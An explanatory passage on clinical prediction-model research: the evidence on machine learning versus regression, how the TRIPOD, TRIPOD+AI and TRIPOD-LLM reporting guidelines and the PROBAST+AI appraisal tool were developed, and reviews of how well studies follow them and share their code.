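The 2019 comparison is now old for such a fast-moving field. It covers papers from 2016 and 2017, and of the 26 studies that used neural networks, 22 used networks with a single hidden layer, the simplest kind. Christodoulou and colleagues also excluded studies based on high-dimensional data, such as measurements of thousands of genes. They had little reliable evidence even for moderately large sets of predictors. Seven studies had more than 100 predictors, and all 23 comparisons in them were at high risk of bias. The median difference in AUC was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression. This does not support the idea that machine learning excels with many predictors, but the evidence is too weak to refute it.

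Newer methods for tables of data work differently from anything in the review. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network that its developers trained on millions of artificial datasets. A user gives it a table of patients with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new patients without further training. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, a range that includes many clinical studies.

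Their datasets came from many fields, however, and medicine may be harder to predict in than most. Christodoulou and colleagues suggested that machine learning does best where the signal is strong compared with the noise, as in recognising handwriting. Two patients with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol can have very different outcomes, and no algorithm can recover information that is missing from the data. The 2019 conclusion is still a reason not to assume that a more flexible method will predict better from a modest number of clinical measurements. It is poor evidence about how the best methods of 2026 compare with regression, and it provides no evidence about images or genetic data.

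Even a fair comparison of AUCs doesn't show whether patients do better when doctors use a model. Doctors may ignore an accurate prediction, or have no useful treatment to offer. Randomised trials can test this by assigning some doctors or patients to the tool and others to usual care. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, already listed 368 trials of AI or machine learning in July 2019.

Collins has since worked on a systematic review of such trials, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, by Kunz, Péquignot and colleagues (2026). Several of his co-authors had presented a broader survey, *Prospective clinical trials evaluating artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2025. Their search for studies published between January 2018 and January 2025 found 6,842 unique records. Only 20 were prospective studies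 of AI in routine care, 13 of them randomised trials. The median number of patients was 1,509, and each study took place in a single country.

The 20 studies make up 0.29% of the records, but this is not the share of AI tools that have reached a trial, because such searches also return reviews, irrelevant papers and several papers about the same tool. Nineteen of the 20 studies met their main goal, but this is weaker support for AI in cardiology than it may seem. Nine of them had a non-inferiority design, in which the tool succeeds if it is not worse than usual care by more than a set margin, and researchers may have left some disappointing trials unpublished. The survey does show that AI tools can pass a prospective test, which few of the studies in Collins's earlier reviews had attempted.

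## The reporting guidelines and whether they work

More than half of the papers in the 2014 review of external validations did not mention missing data, so readers could not tell whether or how well the researchers had handled it. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what authors must disclose so that readers can judge such things. Collins led the writing of TRIPOD, the guideline for studies of prediction models, and of TRIPOD+AI, which replaced it in 2024.

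### Clear reports of bad studies

A study can be fully reported and still be poor. A team might build a model from 90 patients, nine of whom died, and explain in its paper that these were all the patients the hospital had. The report would be clear, but the study would be far too small. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) warn that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool" and refer readers who need one to PROBAST, which Andaur Navarro and colleagues used in their review of machine learning studies.

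*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated that tool, which now has 34 questions. One is whether there was evidence that the sample size was reasonable, and the answer is no for the team with 90 patients. Moons led the project, and Collins was a member of the working group and the paper's second-to-last author.

Sixteen of the questions are about how researchers developed a model and 18 are about how they tested it. In the 2019 version, reviewers rated the "risk of bias" for both. They now rate the quality of the development and the risk of bias in the test, which makes sense because the two can differ. A model built with data from 90 patients may be poor, but another team could still measure its performance accurately in 10,000 new patients.

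Reviewers can answer such questions only if the authors have reported what they did, so PROBAST+AI depends on guidelines like TRIPOD+AI. Reporting and quality also partly overlap. The 2015 version of TRIPOD required authors to explain how they arrived at their sample size, and "we used all the patients we had" was an acceptable answer. TRIPOD+AI also requires them to justify that the number was sufficient, which the team with 90 patients could not honestly do.

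Collins leads the UK work of the EQUATOR Network, which keeps a searchable online library of reporting guidelines. An entry such as *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* gives the full reference and the kind of study the guideline covers. The network also recommends using literature reviews and consensus exercises to write guidelines, and it registers those still in preparation. It can promote a guideline, but only journals and funders can require researchers to follow it.

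### From 129 items to 22

TRIPOD stands for "Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis". Collins, Altman, Moons and Reitsma formed its steering committee. Three earlier reviews had shown the need for it by finding that authors left out important details. Collins had examined 39 papers on models for type 2 diabetes, and other researchers had examined 47 on cancer and 71 from leading general journals.

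Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, describe how they made the checklist. They searched the literature for recommendations, listed 129 possible items and merged these into 76. Twenty-four researchers, health professionals and journal editors rated the items in an online survey. In June 2011 the committee held a three-day meeting in Oxford, where 24 invited experts discussed each of the 76 items and decided whether to keep, merge or drop it. After several more rounds of revision, the committee published the final 22-item checklist in January 2015 and arranged for it to appear in 11 journals.

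Under item 15a, authors must present the full model, including the intercept. This is the constant that a regression adds to the weighted predictors, and it sets the overall level of risk. Suppose a paper on a heart model gives a weight of 0.05 for each year of age and 0.7 for smoking, but omits the intercept. A 60-year-old smoker scores 0.05 × 60 + 0.7 = 3.7. To turn the score into a risk, a doctor needs this formula:

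risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(intercept + score))

The patient's risk is 10% if the intercept is −5.9 and 33% if it is −4.4. A doctor who does not know the intercept cannot tell which risk is right, so cannot use the model. Other researchers could still rank patients by their scores and calculate the AUC, but they could not check calibration. If they estimated an intercept from their own patients, they would be testing a model they had partly built themselves.

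### What TRIPOD+AI added

Researchers who used a random forest or neural network could not follow TRIPOD's item 15a as written, because it requires regression coefficients. Collins and Moons announced an update to TRIPOD in their 2019 comment in *The Lancet* and formed a steering group with six others, including Riley and Reitsma. They compiled 65 candidate items from TRIPOD, other checklists and the machine learning reviews described earlier.

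The group then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals anonymously, see how everyone else rated them, and rate them again. The first round, in spring 2021, had 170 respondents, and the second, the following winter, had 200. To meet the threshold, an item needed at least 70% of respondents to rate it desirable or essential. The group dropped, merged or reworded items that fell short in the first round, and took 59 items into the second.

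Only the item on patient and public involvement missed the threshold in the second round, with 69%. The steering group kept it for discussion. It also held an unplanned meeting with nine members of a public involvement group and revised the draft to make it clearer. At an online meeting on 5 July 2022, Collins and Moons put 17 unsettled items to a vote. Participants discussed each item and then had one minute to vote. The final checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems.

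Experts' agreement that an item is worth reporting doesn't show that reporting it will help patients. The experts were also less varied than their 27 countries suggest, which is awkward for a guideline that puts so much emphasis on fairness. Nearly three quarters of the second-round respondents came from the United Kingdom, the United States, the Netherlands and Canada, and one came from Africa.

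Fairness appears throughout the checklist. Authors must describe known health inequalities, say how well their data represent the people the model is meant for, and report its performance in important subgroups. For example, a model might predict an average risk of 10% in both men and women when the observed risk is 8% in men and 12% in women. With equal numbers of each, the average prediction would match the overall observed risk, even though the model underestimates women's risk by a sixth. Reporting results for each sex would reveal the problem. Authors must also describe any method they used to make the model fairer, but they do not have to use one.

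The open science section covers funding, conflicts of interest, the protocol, registration, data and code. A separate item requires authors to give enough detail for outsiders to obtain predictions for new patients, through a formula, code or an online interface, and to state any restrictions on access. This addresses Collins's 2021 complaint about models that nobody else can obtain, although a company can still comply by stating that its model is proprietary. Authors can likewise satisfy the item on patient involvement by stating that there was none.

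Other items deal with mistakes that Collins had criticised for years. Authors who "correct" an imbalanced outcome must explain why they did so and how they then recalibrated the predicted risks. Those who sort patients into classes must justify the cut-off.

### Guidelines for language models

Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, when they wrote TRIPOD+AI. These models learn to predict the next word in a text and can then summarise records or answer patients' questions. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) extended the checklist to these models in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. Collins was one of five people on the steering group but did not lead the work. Jack Gallifant and Danielle Bitterman drafted the first list of items.

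TRIPOD-LLM has 19 items and 50 subitems. Authors must name the model and its version, explain how they chose their prompts (the instructions typed into the model), and give settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. They must also give the dates of the oldest and newest text used in training and testing. If researchers test a model on exam questions published in 2022 and its training data run to 2023, those data may include the answers.

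Only 32 of the subitems apply to every study. The rest apply only to certain designs and tasks, so someone testing a chatbot does not have to answer questions about summarising documents. A website shows authors the items that apply to their study.

The group registered TRIPOD-LLM in May 2024 and published it the following January, whereas TRIPOD+AI took almost five years from registration to publication. To work this fast, the group shortened the Delphi process, which Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge may have limited the range of opinions. They planned to compensate by having a panel review the checklist every three months. A checklist that changes often can keep up with the technology, but authors have to say which version they followed, and reviews of reporting become harder to compare.

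CHART is a separate guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Some studies could fall under both, and Collins wrote papers in 2025 and 2026 on which generative AI guideline to use and on chatbot studies. Related guidelines cover other stages of research on medical AI: STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI for early testing in clinics, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for trial reports.

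### Whether reporting improved

*TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) tested whether TRIPOD had changed anything. Collins and Moons were co-authors, so they were helping to examine their own guideline. The group compared 32 prediction model papers from 2012 to 2014 with 38 from 2016 and 2017, all from seven leading general medical journals.

| | 2012–2014 | 2016–2017 |
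|---|---|---|
| Checklist items reported, overall | 74% | 76% |
| Calibration reported | 66% | 87% |
| Full model presented | 27% | 42% |
| Participants' characteristics properly described | 50% | 37% |
| Abstract complete | 16% | 8% |

Overall, reporting hardly changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 7, so the study rules out a large improvement in these journals but not a modest one. Reporting improved for 16 items and got worse for 17. With so few papers, some of these changes are probably due to chance. Authors who cited TRIPOD reported no more completely than those who did not.

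The researchers' methods did improve, and more researchers used multiple imputation and tested their models on new patients. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues do not credit TRIPOD with this, because several series of articles on how to build prediction models came out around the same time. They also note that two years may be too short for a guideline to take effect, and that journals with high standards had less room to improve.

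*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) also found poor reporting, in a review of 53 studies. Average adherence was 38.1% for regression models, scored against TRIPOD, and 28.4% for machine learning models, scored against TRIPOD+AI. The two methods can't be fairly compared on these figures, because the checklists differ and nearly all of the studies appeared in 2020 or 2021, before TRIPOD+AI existed. The regression figure is harder to excuse, because TRIPOD had been out for five years when the pandemic began. Only 30% of the studies even stated that they followed it, though researchers were in a hurry.

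Other reviewers have reported much higher scores. *Risk prediction models for cardiac rupture after acute myocardial infarction*, a 2026 review, reported average adherence to TRIPOD of 74.2%, and *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, from 2025, reported average adherence to TRIPOD+AI of 60%. Some of the variation may come from the scoring. A title, for example, must identify the type of study, the prediction model, the target population and the outcome. A strict reviewer gives no credit to a title with only three of these, while a lenient one might give most of the credit. De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, including Collins, published a standard scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) to make future reviews easier to compare.

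The reviews had similar findings on sample size, whatever their overall scores. No study in the covid-19 or cardiac rupture reviews fully reported how its authors had calculated the number of patients they needed. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure*, a 2025 review of 50 studies, had the same result. Authors readily describe their aims, but they may be reluctant to report a sample size calculation because it could show that they had too few patients.

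Authors also tend to skip the newer items. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a 2026 review, covered nine studies of breast cancer reports. One fully reported how its authors dealt with fairness, and eight did not mention patient involvement. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, also from 2026, covered eight studies. None gave its prompts in full, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM. These are small reviews of a new field, and some researchers may have finished their studies before the guidelines came out.

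### Who shares their code

*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026), which Collins and Moons co-authored, is a much larger review. It covers 3,967 open-access papers on prediction models that cited TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI by August 2025. The team used a language model, GPT-5.2, to find statements about code, and checked its work against 500 papers that two people had read. They found that 482 papers, or 12.2%, had shared code. The rate across the field is probably lower, because researchers who cite a reporting guideline are likely to care more than most about transparency.

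In 2025, researchers shared code for 30 of the 101 papers that cited TRIPOD+AI (29.7%) and 42 of the 356 that cited only TRIPOD (11.8%). The guideline may have caused the difference, because TRIPOD+AI has an item on code and the original checklist did not. But researchers chose which guideline to cite, and those who chose TRIPOD+AI may have differed in other ways, such as using machine learning more often or publishing in journals that expect code.

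Differences between journals could produce almost the same gap in code sharing even if the guideline had no effect. In an invented example, authors share code in 50% of papers in computing-oriented journals and 10% of papers in clinical journals, whichever guideline they cite. If half of the TRIPOD+AI papers but only 5% of the TRIPOD papers are in computing-oriented journals, the overall rates are 30% and 12%, which nearly match the observed figures. Real journals do differ this much. The rate was 71.4% in *Nature Communications* and zero in 17 of the 71 journals with more than ten papers. Comparing papers within the same journal would help, and a trial that randomly assigned authors to a checklist would be better still.

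Shared code is also often hard to use. Sounack and colleagues examined 380 repositories, the online folders in which researchers store code. Only 52.1% had an introductory file that explained what the code was for and what it should produce, and only 21.6% specified which versions of other software the code needed. Without that information, a program that worked in 2022 may fail or give different results today. Collins is working with Tom Pollard and others on TRIPOD-Code, an extension that will set out what a repository should contain.

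### Too many checklists and too little enforcement

TRIPOD-Code will add to the existing versions of TRIPOD for abstracts, data from several hospitals, systematic reviews and language models. Another, for study protocols, has been in preparation. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues noted that a single study may also fall under guidelines for diagnostic tests or tumour markers, and that its authors may struggle to satisfy them all within a journal's word limit.

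Collins and his co-authors have partly answered this criticism. They wrote one checklist for regression and machine learning instead of two, included the checklist for abstracts in it, and let authors move details to a supplement. They also told researchers to stop using the 2015 version, but 356 of the 468 papers from 2025 in the code-sharing review cited only that version. Some of those authors had probably written their papers before April 2024, but many others either had not heard of the update or had ignored it.

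Another objection is that authors may fill in a checklist without changing what they write. In the before-and-after study, the five papers that included a completed checklist reported 80% of the items on average, only slightly more than the rest. Collins and colleagues recommend that authors give the page or line where each item appears so that an editor can check quickly. They also hoped that the item on patient involvement would lead to more than "a mere tick box exercise", though a researcher can satisfy it with one sentence saying that no patients were consulted. Even then, readers learn something they might not otherwise have known.

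Journals could do more to enforce the guidelines. Of the seven in the before-and-after study, only the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *PLOS Medicine* required authors to submit a completed checklist. Reporting was no better in those three, but this is weak evidence against enforcement. The researchers looked up the journals' rules several years after the papers had appeared, and did not know which rules had applied at the time or how carefully editors had checked what authors submitted. They recommended that editors check the completed checklists and journals publish them, but thought it even more important to train researchers to use the checklist.

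Stricter journal rules may have more effect on code sharing. Editors at *npj Digital Medicine* reserve the right to reject a paper if important code is unavailable, and 57.1% of papers there shared code, far above the average, though this may partly reflect the kind of researcher who publishes there. Across journals, higher rates of sharing did not necessarily go with better repositories, perhaps because an editor can easily see whether a paper links to its code but has to run the code to find out whether it works.
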